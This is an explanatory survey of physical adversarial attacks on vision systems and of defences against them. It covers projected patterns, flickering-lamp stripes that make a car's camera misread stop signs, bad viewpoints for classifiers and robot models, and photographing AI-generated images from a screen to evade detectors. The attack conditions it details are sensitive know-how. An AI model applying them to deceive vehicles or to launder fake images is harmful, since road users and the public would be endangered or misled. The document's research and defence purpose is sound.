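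The team tested the method on five scenes, with 20 new camera positions for each. In one scene, where an envelope was the target, these positions were 63 to 75 centimetres from the object and up to 57° to the side. A trial is one photograph judged by one classifier, and each rate below covers 900 trials:

| Method | Any wrong label | The attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA (2022), designed for one view | 58.33% | 7.22% |
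| CAPAA (2025), designed for one view | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA, separate pattern for each classifier | 67.11% | 21.78% |
| VIPA, one pattern for all three classifiers | 74.89% | 32.00% |

Huang also co-wrote both of the older methods, so the comparison amounts to a retest by someone who knows them well. The first column may overstate the success of all four methods. The team treated the label a classifier gave from most viewpoints under plain grey light as correct, so any viewpoint where the classifier already gave a different label would count as a successful attack. The targeted rates are much less prone to this problem, and VIPA's lead is proportionally larger on them.

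A second experiment varied the number of viewpoints in the search. It used three new scenes, because the team had already taken the first five apart:

| Viewpoints in the search | Any wrong label | The attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% |

Success was still rising at 18 viewpoints, so adding more might help. The same method with the same number of viewpoints reached 51% here and 32% on the earlier scenes, which shows how much success depends on the object.

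Han and colleagues call the attack "classifier-agnostic", meaning that one pattern fools several classifiers. They designed it with full access to the internals of the same three classifiers they tested it on, so it is unclear how well it would work on other classifiers.

The attacker also needs a stationary object and about an hour of computing for each scene. Even a slight movement spoils the projector's alignment with the surface. Dark objects absorb too much of the light, and plants with dense leaves are too intricate to reconstruct. These conditions are easier to meet in a room than beside a road. The paper does not test a countermeasure.

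### How a flickering lamp paints stripes

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. If a lamp flickers during the exposure, some rows catch more of its light than others, and the picture has stripes. People see only steady light, because they stop noticing flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 flashes a second, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*.

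If each row starts t_r seconds after the one above it and the lamp repeats its cycle every P seconds, then

rows per cycle = P / t_r

If t_r is 20 microseconds and the lamp is on for half a millisecond and off for half a millisecond, P is 1 millisecond and each cycle covers 1,000 / 20 = 50 rows. Each cycle produces a bright stripe and a dark stripe of about 25 rows each, so a sign 100 rows tall in the picture gets two pairs of stripes. Red, green and blue lamps on separate schedules can produce stripes of different colours.

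The exposure time t_e decides how strong the stripes are. Each row records the average of the lamp's brightness f over its own exposure:

g(y) = (1 / t_e) · ∫ f(t) dt, from t = y · t_r to t = y · t_r + t_e

The value of a pixel in row y is the ambient light plus g(y) times what the lamp would add if it stayed on. For the lamp above, the extremes are:

| Exposure | Brightest row | Darkest row |
|---|---|---|
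| 0.25 ms | 100% of the lamp's light | 0% |
| 0.5 ms | 100% | 0% |
| 1 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 ms | 67% | 33% |
| 4.5 ms | 56% | 44% |

At an exposure of 1 millisecond, every row catches exactly one cycle and the stripes vanish. At longer exposures they return only faintly. Slowing the lamp down does not fix this. For full contrast, the lamp must stay off for at least as long as the exposure, so a 4-millisecond exposure needs a cycle of at least 8 milliseconds. One cycle then covers at least 400 rows, and the sign, which spans 100 rows, gets a broad gradient instead of stripes.

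The spinning infrared display described earlier needs the opposite, an exposure long enough for a full turn. A camera with longer exposures would therefore be safer from flickering lamps but more vulnerable to the display.

### From a coffee mug to a road test

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, were the first to use these stripes to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They could not control when the camera took the picture, so the stripes could start at any height. Their white-box search therefore averaged over all possible starting points and over changes in angle, distance and colour.

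Stripes cannot imitate everything. In simulation, the attack got a coffee mug classified as "perfume" in 99% of cases, but a rifle classified as "binoculars" in only 35%, even though the team had picked target labels that suited stripes.

With a real mug, lamp and phone camera, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs at an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750. It recognised the mug in every control photograph taken without the flicker. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second and weakened as the room got brighter. Sayles and colleagues expected the attack to be a threat mainly in low or controlled indoor light, for example where a hacked smart bulb is near a doorbell camera.

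A moving car is harder to fool because its camera takes many pictures. If the camera starts a frame every 33.3 milliseconds and the lamp repeats its pattern every 33.1 milliseconds, the stripes shift by 0.2 milliseconds, or 10 rows, between frames. They would cross the 100-row sign in ten frames, and the classifier's answer would keep changing. The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches.

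Guo and colleagues dealt with both problems in a system called GhostStripe. It repeats the pattern at exactly the camera's frame rate, so the stripes stay still. A roadside rangefinder measures the distance to the car, and the system stretches the pattern to match the size of the sign in the picture. The basic version does not detect when each frame starts, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the sign gets. The targeted version also requires a sensor on the power cable of the victim's camera, so the attacker needs access to the car.

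In the road test, a car drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, with an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second. The sign was fully in view from 32 metres down to 10, which takes about 8 seconds at this speed. The targeted version aimed for "priority road", which tells a driver not to stop. The table gives averages over the drives, and a trial is one frame:

| Method | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong label |
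|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Sayles and colleagues' method | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, untargeted | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe, targeted, without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe, targeted | At least 89.5% | 83.2% |

The second row is a retest of the older method under harder conditions. The method still caused errors in half the frames, but the errors were inconsistent, and a car that compares successive frames might detect this. The last two rows show how much of the success depends on following the car.

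The rate of up to 94% in the paper's abstract comes from the best drive with the untargeted version. If any wrong label counts as a success, half of the drives with that version exceeded 96.8%, but the average was only 81.5%, so some drives must have had much lower rates.

The main figures come from white-box attacks. Black-box versions did about as well when targeted (82.4%) and somewhat worse when untargeted (73.4%). In tests with a stationary camera, the yield sign was harder to disguise, perhaps because of its distinctive triangular shape. The untargeted black-box attack never succeeded on it, and the targeted one produced the attacker's label in only 10% of frames.

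Speeds of up to 30 km/h made no clear difference, but distance did. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 47% of frames when the sign first came into view, and in over 80% within 25 metres. The lamp's light weakens with distance, and a more distant sign covers fewer rows of the image, which makes its stripes blurrier.

Bright sunshine drowns out the lamp, and Guo and colleagues advise against direct sun on the sign. In dim light the lamp stands out more, but cameras tend to use longer exposures, which blur the stripes. The attack should therefore work best in moderate light.

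The attacker must also know the camera's specifications, have access to the sign-reading model and target one car at a time. The road test used a small eight-layer classifier, and the results may not apply to newer models.

### What would stop the stripes

No team has measured a purpose-built countermeasure to these stripes. The closest evidence comes from tests of exposure time. On Guo and colleagues' scale model of a road, the targeted attack failed completely at an exposure of 1/250 of a second, but the classifier still made other mistakes when the sign was near. Exposures this long also blur moving objects, and Guo and colleagues note that cars usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second.

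A global shutter prevents the stripes because it exposes all rows at the same time. A flickering lamp could then only change the brightness or colour of the whole sign from one frame to the next. Exposing the rows in random order would scatter the stripes across the picture. Guo and colleagues list both options and warn that they would make the camera more expensive.

A second camera might also help, because GhostStripe fits its pattern to one camera's specifications. The processing inside a camera can matter too. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that fooled a classifier behind one camera's image processor but not those behind others. A second camera only helps, though, if the car compares what its cameras record. Guo and colleagues point out that Baidu's Apollo driving system reads traffic lights with its telephoto camera and keeps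 the wide-angle one as a backup. If a car read signs the same way, an attacker would only have to fool the main camera.

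## Unusual viewing angles

Moving the camera changes the picture, as lamps, film and projectors do. An attack that works from the front may fail from the side, and an unusual angle may make a model fail even without an attack.

The same geometry applies to both. If a flat sign is W pixels wide when the camera faces it squarely, its width from an angle θ at the same distance is about

w = W · cos θ

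A sign that is 40 pixels wide from the front is 20 pixels wide at 60° and 7 at 80°, while its height stays the same. Doubling the distance halves both the width and the height.

For a camera on a car, distance changes a sign's appearance more than angle does. Suppose a sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path. As the car goes from 30 metres away to 10, the viewing angle grows from about 6° to 17°. This narrows the sign by 4% at most, while the sign becomes three times as large in the picture.

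### Stop signs in 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical attacks would not trouble a moving car. They altered photographs of 100 stop signs with three standard methods for digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table shows the share of prints that the detector YOLO found:

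| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered as little as possible | 34% | 33% |

A pattern of this kind works best at one particular scale. The 20-step method cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres but hardly changed it at 1.5 metres, where the same effect would have lowered it from 28% to about 12%. The pattern was probably too fine for the camera to resolve from there. Coarser patterns had a proportionally larger effect at the longer distance. In a smaller test with 30 signs, using patterns designed on a sign classifier, the one-step version lowered recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

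Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. They report that the detector rarely got the altered signs wrong, but give no rate. In one drive it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames. Their only evidence on angle comes from one laboratory trial. The detector labelled an altered sign as a toilet from one angle, about 20 centimetres away, and as a stop sign from every other angle. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most views.

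Athalye and colleagues responded with the 3D-printed turtle and baseball described earlier. The baseball was the less successful of the two, yet the classifier recognised it in only 10 of 100 photographs taken from all around it. The results differ because Lu's team calculated each pattern for one fixed picture, whereas Athalye's team used expectation over transformation to allow for the object being turned in any direction.

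The two results are compatible because Athalye's team varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3 units, a factor of 1.2, while Lu's team tripled theirs. Another difference is that the turtle fooled a classifier, not a detector that must find a sign in a street. In October 2017, Lu's group followed up with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, using data from another team that had attacked signs.

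The word "currently" was justified, because thermal car stickers designed to work from every side later hid real cars from a detector. The drives past the patterned infrared lamp also showed that voting over frames is a weaker defence than it seemed in 2017.

### Searching for bad viewpoints

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only an object's pose, not its surface. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models, kept the 30 most realistic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered them against a plain background. A pose consists of three rotations (yaw, pitch and roll) and three shifts (sideways, up or down, and in depth). As a control, they rendered 36 ordinary views of each object, and the classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of them correctly.

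With all six numbers chosen at random, the median share of correct labels was 3.09%. The often-repeated claim that classifiers fail on 97% of poses comes from this result. It does not mean that a car would misread 97% of the buses on the road, because the random poses included buses standing on their noses. Many objects also appeared tiny, since they were placed up to 28 units away, compared with 4 to 8 units in the ordinary views.

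A second test started from poses the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 10° of yaw, 8° of pitch or 9° of roll. However, the starting poses came from the random sample, so some may already have been close to causing an error.

The search can also aim for a particular wrong label. The computer nudges each of the six numbers up and down, renders both versions and measures how the classifier's score for the target label changes. It then adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process up to 100 times. This method reached the target label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. The task was made easier by choosing target labels that random poses had often produced.

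Alcorn and colleagues found that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. But AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so this overlap is almost no evidence that the two models share particular weak spots. The detector YOLOv3 got 75.5% of those same poses wrong, but there is no comparable figure for random poses.

One bad viewpoint is of limited use, because nobody can place a camera at exactly the calculated position and a 3D model never matches the real object perfectly. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for whole regions of bad viewpoints. They also did without a ready-made mesh. Their software learns a neural radiance field, a network that predicts the colour and density of every point in space, from pictures of an object taken from many sides. It can then render the object from any new position. The search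 looks for the distribution p of viewpoints that gives the highest value of

𝔼_v∼p [ L( f( R(v) ), y ) ] + λ · H(p)

R(v) is the rendered picture from viewpoint v, f is the classifier, y is the true label, and L is the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The entropy H measures how spread out the viewpoints are, and λ sets how much weight H gets. Suppose the average loss is 5 in a region 1° wide and 4 in a region 20° wide. If the viewpoints are spread evenly, H is the natural logarithm of the width in degrees, so it is 0 for the narrow region and about 3 for the wide one. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 5 and about 5.5, so the search chooses the wide region, where a real camera is more likely to be.

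The method needs only the classifier's outputs. According to the survey *RenderBender* (2024), the vision transformer ViT-B/16 withstood it better than the older ResNet-50.

### Hidden views and rare views

A model may fail at an odd angle because the picture lacks the information it needs, or because its training pictures included few such views. At 88°, a sign 40 pixels wide from the front shrinks to between 1 and 2 pixels. A stop sign and a yield sign then look nearly the same, and a model has to give identical answers for identical pictures. The ceiling camera in the face recognition trial had a milder form of this problem when a person's brow hid the eyes. By contrast, people easily recognise a school bus on its side, and more training could help a model to do the same.

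Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for both kinds of failure in nine vision foundation models, including CLIP and DINOv2. These general-purpose models turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that other software then uses. The team gave each viewpoint v an instability score:

s(v) = the average of d( f(v), f(u) ) over all nearby viewpoints u

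Here f(v) is the list of features for the picture from viewpoint v, and d measures how much two lists differ. A high score means a small step to the side changes the features a lot. The team labelled the top 3% of viewpoints by score as unstable, so the study cannot show how common such views are.

It then split the unstable views into two groups. In "accidental" views, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting is seen exactly from the edge. The others are views that were probably rare in the training data. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's features and tested it on new objects. These are averages over the nine models:

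| Pictures | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings of household products | 94% | 80% | 71% |
| Frames from real videos | 97% | 88% | 75% |

On the real videos, accuracy on rare views ranged from 74% to 99% depending on the model, while no model exceeded 87% on accidental views. The views classed as accidental also overlapped much more between models (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those classed as rare (0.12). This fits the explanation, because the models differ in their training data but the geometry is the same for all of them. The software that sorted the views was imperfect. It matched a person's judgement of accidental views in 78% of cases on average, and some unstable frames in the videos were just blurred or blocked.

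The small classifier probably reached 71% accuracy on views that hide the shape by learning to make good guesses, for instance that a thin vertical line in a furniture catalogue is usually a picture frame. Without the extra training, CLIP put the right label among its top five for only 3% of the accidental views in the renderings. Training can improve such guesses, but it cannot recover the shape that the view hides.

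Newer models that answer questions about pictures still have trouble with geometric changes. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that turning a picture upside down did more harm on one benchmark than 39 of 42 other distortions at full strength. A mild blur that displaces nearby pixels lowered scores by about 8 percentage points, while a severe loss of brightness lowered them by less than 2. They edited existing pictures rather than moving a camera, so this is only indirect evidence about viewing angles.

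### Robots whose camera has moved

Camera position matters most in robot control. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl", into robot arm movements. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark tests in which success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera moved. In a simulation in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model π₀, trained from a single camera position, completed 65.3% of tasks, but only 6.3% after the camera rotated 15° around the robot.

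The objects are still in plain view after such a small rotation, but the model has learned to link positions in the picture with arm movements, and that link depends on the camera's position. If the arm sets off 15° in the wrong direction towards a cup 30 centimetres away, it ends up 8 centimetres from the cup. Heo's team saw something similar with a real arm, which moved close to the right object and then failed to grasp it.

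### Training on more views

To reduce these errors, Alcorn's team added the bad viewpoints to AlexNet's training data, but the model mostly learned what the 30 training objects look like from all sides. Its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects of the same kinds, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, attribute part of the problem to ViewFool's search, which finds one region of viewpoints that fool the classifier per object. A classifier can learn to handle that region and still fail elsewhere. Their method searches for several regions at once, trains the classifier on pictures from them, and repeats the search against the improved classifier. It also shares the viewpoints it finds between objects of the same class. They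 built a set of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes for this, and report that the gains carry over to new objects.

In *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested robots that follow written directions through buildings, using camera viewpoints inside and outside the range used in training. During training, the software receives each scene from the usual camera position and from a randomly shifted one, and learns to produce similar features for both. A frozen copy of the original model also proposes places to go next from the usual view, and the new model learns to match these proposals from the shifted view.

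With the camera up to half a metre higher or lower and tilted by up to 30°, the success rate in unfamiliar simulated buildings rose from 46.8% to 54.6%. Retraining on shifted views without these two additions raised it to only 49.8%. At the usual camera position, the success rate rose slightly, from 56.7% to 58.3%.

To test the model outside its training range, the team trained a second version on shifts of up to 0.4 metres and 20°, and tested both versions at 0.5 metres and 30°:

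| Camera position in the test | Original model | Trained up to this position | Trained on the smaller range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m lower, tilted 30° one way | 36.3% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 m higher, tilted 30° the other way | 46.6% | 52.3% | 52.1% |

The smaller range kept 81% of the gain in one position and 96% in the other. But these positions are only 10 centimetres and 10° beyond what the model had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform further outside its training range.

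Sun and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot, whose camera was 5 centimetres below the range of heights used in training. The number of successful runs out of 25 rose from 7 to 11 in an office and from 5 to 12 in a lounge. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small.

### Correcting for the camera

Another approach leaves the robot's model as it is and corrects the picture. Heo and colleagues used a separate model that takes the pictures from the moved camera and generates the view from the old position, about 30 times a second. In simulation, they moved the camera facing the robot by up to 15 centimetres and 60°. A trial here is one attempt at a task:

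| Method | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model π₀.₅, unchanged | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% |
| Further training on varied views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Corrected picture | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

Training on varied views nearly doubled success at large viewpoint shifts but lowered it at small ones. Training on varied views of one task also lowered success from new viewpoints on the other nine.

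The correction works only if the generated picture is good. On the longest tasks, the unchanged model had an average success rate of 49.0%. Warping the picture as if the whole scene were a flat surface lowered this to 31.7%. Using the view-generating model lowered it to 33.2% before that model was tuned on simulated scenes, and raised it to 88.6% afterward. In tests with a real arm, on four tasks with ten runs each, the untuned version brought success back to about the level of the original camera position. The method needs the exact positions of the old and new cameras, and it can fail if the new camera cannot see part of the scene.

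Li's team wanted to avoid measuring the camera's position. Their system, CamVLA, outputs a movement as it would appear in the picture, along with an estimate of how the camera is rotated relative to the robot. If R is this rotation and τ is the camera's position, a movement from point p₀ to point p₁ becomes

(R p₁ + τ) − (R p₀ + τ) = R (p₁ − p₀)

The position cancels out, so only errors in the rotation affect the movement. The team tested this with real cameras and a real arm, using training data from five camera positions. Each figure covers 300 attempts:

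| Camera rotated by | π₀ | π₀ with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helped at every angle, including 0°, which means much of the gain is a general improvement. At 15°, π₀ kept 25% of its original success rate without CamVLA and 37% with it, so the loss was steep even with CamVLA.

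In simulation, CamVLA succeeded in 51.4% of attempts from camera positions between its training views when those views were 15° apart, but in only 21.2% when they were 45° apart. Giving the system the true camera position raised the 21.2% only to 26.3%, so most of the loss comes from the unfamiliar look of the scene.

### What a second camera adds

A second camera is the only one of these remedies that can recover hidden information. Suppose two cameras at right angles to each other are equally far from a sign that faces somewhere between them. If one sees the sign at an angle θ, the other sees it at 90° − θ. In the worst case, both see it at 45°, and a sign that would be 40 pixels wide head-on is still 28 pixels wide in each picture. None of these studies measured how much a second camera helps a sign detector.

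A second camera can mislead a tester, as the robot studies show. Li and colleagues left out the camera on the robot's wrist because a model could appear robust by relying on that camera's unchanged view. Heo's team moved one camera at a time and found this kind of dependence in GeoAware-VLA, a model that extracts 3D information from several views. It succeeded in 86.1% of attempts when the camera facing the robot had moved. In a test on the longest tasks, it succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when the wrist camera had moved.

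## AI-generated pictures photographed from a screen

Recapture means photographing an existing picture, whereas in all the cases so far the camera points at a real object. People often do this without meaning to fool any software. *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fake video of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law, which ran on television and then spread on X as a phone recording of the screen.

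The new file comes from a genuine camera. This weakens software that detects AI-generated pictures, and it limits what a digital signature from a camera can prove. (A screen held up to a face camera is a separate problem, because there the software has to establish that a live person is present.)

### What the detectors look for

Early detectors of AI-generated images looked for pixel-level traces, according to *Simplicity Prevails* by Zhou, He and colleagues (2026). Many generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint regular pattern such as a checkerboard. Suppose the brightness of neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky alternates between 102 and 98. Nobody would notice, but software that measures how often the brightness rises and falls would find a sharp peak at one cycle every two pixels.

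Later detectors measured reconstruction error. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator in recent years, starts from noise and removes it step by step. The detector DIRE turns a picture x into noise, lets a diffusion model rebuild it as R(x), and measures the difference:

e = | x − R(x) |

The error is usually smaller for AI-generated pictures, because they already look like something a diffusion model would produce.

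Newer detectors often use features that describe objects, layout and style more than single pixels. A vision foundation model, such as the CLIP and DINOv2 models in the viewing-angle tests, extracts these features, and a small classifier uses them to classify the picture as real or AI-generated.

### What a second photograph changes

The lens blurs the screen slightly, which averages neighbouring pixels. A checkerboard of pixels alternating between 102 and 98 becomes a uniform 100, so the pattern disappears. *Déjà VAE* reports that in a 2026 test, detectors that look for traces of an image generator's autoencoder lost 19 to 27 points after a mild blur, or after one resize and re-save.

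The camera also resamples the picture, since its pixels do not line up with those on the screen. Any trace that survives the blur has a different spacing in the photograph. If the picture appears 30% larger, for example, a pattern that repeated every 2 pixels repeats every 2.6, a spacing the detector may not check. Colours shift too, because the screen mixes them from its own red, green and blue light and the camera applies its own white balance.

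Finally, the sensor adds fresh noise, which is a particular problem for reconstruction error. As a simplified example, suppose that the error is 2 units for AI-generated pictures and 6 for photographs, and that the detector draws the line at 4. If recapture adds 5 units of noise that the diffusion model cannot reproduce, and independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, the new values are

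- AI-generated picture: √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4
- photograph: √(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8

Both are now above the line, so the detector calls both pictures real.

Meaning-level features should suffer least. A hand with six fingers still has six fingers in a photograph of the screen.

### How moiré forms

A screen is a fine grid of glowing dots, and a camera samples it once per pixel. Suppose that the grid completes 0.95 cycles per camera pixel. Each pixel then catches the grid 0.05 of a cycle earlier than the previous pixel did. After 1 / 0.05 = 20 pixels the two grids are back in step, so the picture shows coarse bands that repeat every 20 pixels. Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Moiré Video Authentication*, give the general formula for two overlapping grids with periods p₁ and p₂:

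p_m = p₁ · p₂ / | p₁ − p₂ |

Here the camera's period is 1 pixel and the screen's is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.053 pixels, which again gives 20.

The width of the bands is very sensitive to the camera's distance from the screen. If the camera moves 2% closer, the grid looks larger and completes 0.931 cycles per pixel, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.069 and the bands narrow to about 14.5 pixels. If the camera moves 2% back, they widen to about 32 pixels. For a phone 35 centimetres from a screen, 2% is 7 millimetres, so the bands can change from frame to frame in a handheld video.

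Moiré is faint but not negligible. A camera pixel that averages light over its full width keeps only about 5% of the contrast of a grid this fine. But if the grid's brightness varies by 200 units, the moiré bands still vary by about 10, more than the 4-unit checkerboard in the example above.

### RRDataset

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured the combined effect of these changes. In September 2025 they released RRDataset, which contains 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated pictures. Six in ten show subjects such as wars, floods and political events, and the rest show everyday life.

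The team recaptured all 20,000 pictures, randomly assigning each with equal probability to one of four methods: scanning a colour print, photographing a print, photographing a screen, or photographing a projection. Each picture kept its original label, so a phone photograph of an AI-generated picture of a flood still counted as AI-generated.

Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors, nearly all of which they had trained on pictures from one older generator and then tuned on part of RRDataset. They also tested 10 general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The table shows the share of pictures labelled correctly, before and after recapture, for six of the detectors and one vision-language model:

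| Model | What it relies on | AI-generated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | Reconstruction error | 89.72% → 1.42% | 98.25% → 98.89% |
| DNF | Noise estimates from a diffusion model | 90.62% → 0.05% | 99.05% → 99.98% |
| SAFE | Pixel-level traces | 98.29% → 2.29% | 88.22% → 98.82% |
| DRCT | Training on diffusion reconstructions | 93.52% → 64.34% | 95.52% → 96.22% |
| GramNet | Texture | 81.34% → 79.45% | 74.65% → 62.02% |
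| AIDE | Meaning-level features and noise patterns | 78.95% → 76.04% | 78.94% → 83.13% |
| GPT-4o | General knowledge of pictures | 96.30% → 69.23% | 92.68% → 76.92% |

Recapture removes the traces these detectors detect and adds those of a real camera, so they label more pictures real, whether or not the pictures are AI-generated. This raised accuracy on real pictures for 10 of the 17 detectors, but it doesn't show that they got better at recognising photographs. DNF comes very close to labelling every picture real, which would score 0% on AI-generated pictures and 100% on real ones.

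Averaging the two columns removes this advantage. After recapture, DIRE and DNF both score about 50%, no better than chance. DRCT (80.3%) and AIDE (79.6%) score about the same, although DRCT dropped far more. AIDE's steadiness looks impressive partly because it started at only 79%.

GramNet, by contrast, still caught most of the AI-generated pictures but wrongly flagged 38% of recaptured real ones, up from 25%. This may be because the regular patterns of screens and prints resemble the textures it uses to detect AI-generated pictures.

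A detector that works on compressed pictures may still fail on recaptured ones. Li and colleagues also sent the pictures through social media and messaging apps two to six times. After this repeated compression, DIRE and DNF caught as many AI-generated pictures as before, whereas SAFE's detection rate fell below 1%. Compression mostly removes fine detail, while a camera also adds its own. This may explain why reconstruction error still worked after compression but not after recapture.

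The main results pool the four methods, and only about a quarter of the recaptured pictures were photographs of a screen. A detector could therefore do better or worse on those photographs than it does in the table.

### How people did

The team also tested 192 people, each of whom judged 120 pictures on a 4K display without a time limit. Half of the pictures were AI-generated. One group saw everyday scenes and the other saw the news-like subjects. Afterwards everyone looked at a few further examples from RRDataset and took a second test:

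| Group and test | AI-generated, original | AI-generated, recaptured | Real, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, first test | 64.87% | 41.98% | 83.50% |
| Everyday scenes, second test | 66.42% | 63.24% | 79.70% |
| News-like subjects, first test | 46.21% | 29.17% | 65.15% |
| News-like subjects, second test | 58.61% | 38.42% | 86.76% |

On recaptured pictures of news-like subjects, people averaged 47%, slightly worse than chance, before seeing the examples and 63% afterwards. Li and colleagues see this as rapid learning, but they describe no control group that took the test twice without seeing the examples, so some of the gain may come from practice.

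In this group, 89% of people said they choose "AI-generated" when they can't decide. This does not match their answers in the first test, where they called 71% of the recaptured AI-generated pictures real.

A similar hint helped vision-language models. GPT-4o's average accuracy on recaptured pictures rose from 73.1% to 78.6% when the prompt included an explanation of how sharing and recapture alter a picture and an instruction to focus on the content.

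### Simple classifiers on newer foundation models

Zhou and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of detector on RRDataset. They trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, on top of unchanged foundation models released in 2025. The classifier's training pictures came from a single older generator.

| Detector | AI-generated, original | AI-generated, recaptured | Real, recaptured |
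|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 79.2% | 6.6% | 92.8% |
| CNNSpot | 18.9% | 6.8% | 98.6% |
| NPR | 74.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 29.8% | 96.1% |
| Linear, on Perception Encoder | 94.9% | 54.8% | 91.3% |
| Linear, on SigLIP 2 | 93.1% | 55.9% | 88.5% |
| Linear, on DINOv3 | 93.0% | 64.7% | 96.4% |
| Linear, on MetaCLIP 2 | 93.9% | 71.9% | 79.1% |

DINOv3 would be the better choice for most purposes, although MetaCLIP 2's 72% detection rate is the best-known figure from this test. If a newsroom received 1,000 recaptured pictures, 100 of them AI-generated, the MetaCLIP 2 classifier would, at these rates, catch 72 of the AI-generated pictures and wrongly flag 188 real ones. The DINOv3 classifier would catch 65 and wrongly flag 32.

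The table also understates how well specialised detectors can perform. It omits AIDE and DRCT, which held up best in Li and colleagues' test, and the specialised detectors it includes were not tuned on RRDataset. With tuning, NPR caught 39% of recaptured AI-generated pictures, compared with 8% in the table.

Other results also fit the idea that meaning-level features survive recapture while pixel-level traces do not. DDA detects traces of the autoencoder, the part of many generators that turns a compressed grid of numbers into a picture. It recognised 95% of real photographs that had been passed through one such autoencoder, while the linear classifiers recognised 7% or fewer. The linear classifiers therefore rely little on this trace, and their performance fell much less than DDA's when recapture destroyed it.

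Zhou and colleagues think the newer models do well because their training data included many AI-generated pictures. To test this, they compared the standard DINOv3 with a version trained only on satellite images. On another set of pictures, the standard version detected 89.5% of the AI-generated ones and the satellite version 12.1%. But satellite images also lack faces, rooms and nearly everything else in those pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on AI-generated ones.

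Other work from 2026 also found that detectors perform worse on recaptured pictures. The detector in *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) caught 76.74% of RRDataset's AI-generated pictures before recapture and 45.36% after. *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports clear losses for every method it compares. Its own detector, which builds on DINOv3, had the highest average accuracy across original, shared and recaptured pictures.

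### Deepfake videos filmed from a screen

In October 2025 Tariq and colleagues published a similar test for deepfakes, videos in which software has swapped or altered a face. They took 401 real and 401 fake videos from five public collections and played them on four monitors. Two phones filmed each monitor from 35 centimetres away, with the room lights on and off, which gave 12,832 recordings.

They ran 15 detectors on the recordings and report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video. Random guessing scores 50%. The AUC fell by 10.7 percentage points on average and by 25.4 at most. CCViT, the best detector, fell from 95.0% to about 84.5%, while FTCN fell from 90.2% to between 65.3% and 70.6%, depending on the monitor. The two monitors with the strongest moiré caused the largest drops, about 11.5 points each, compared with 8 to 10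 for the others. Room lighting made little difference.

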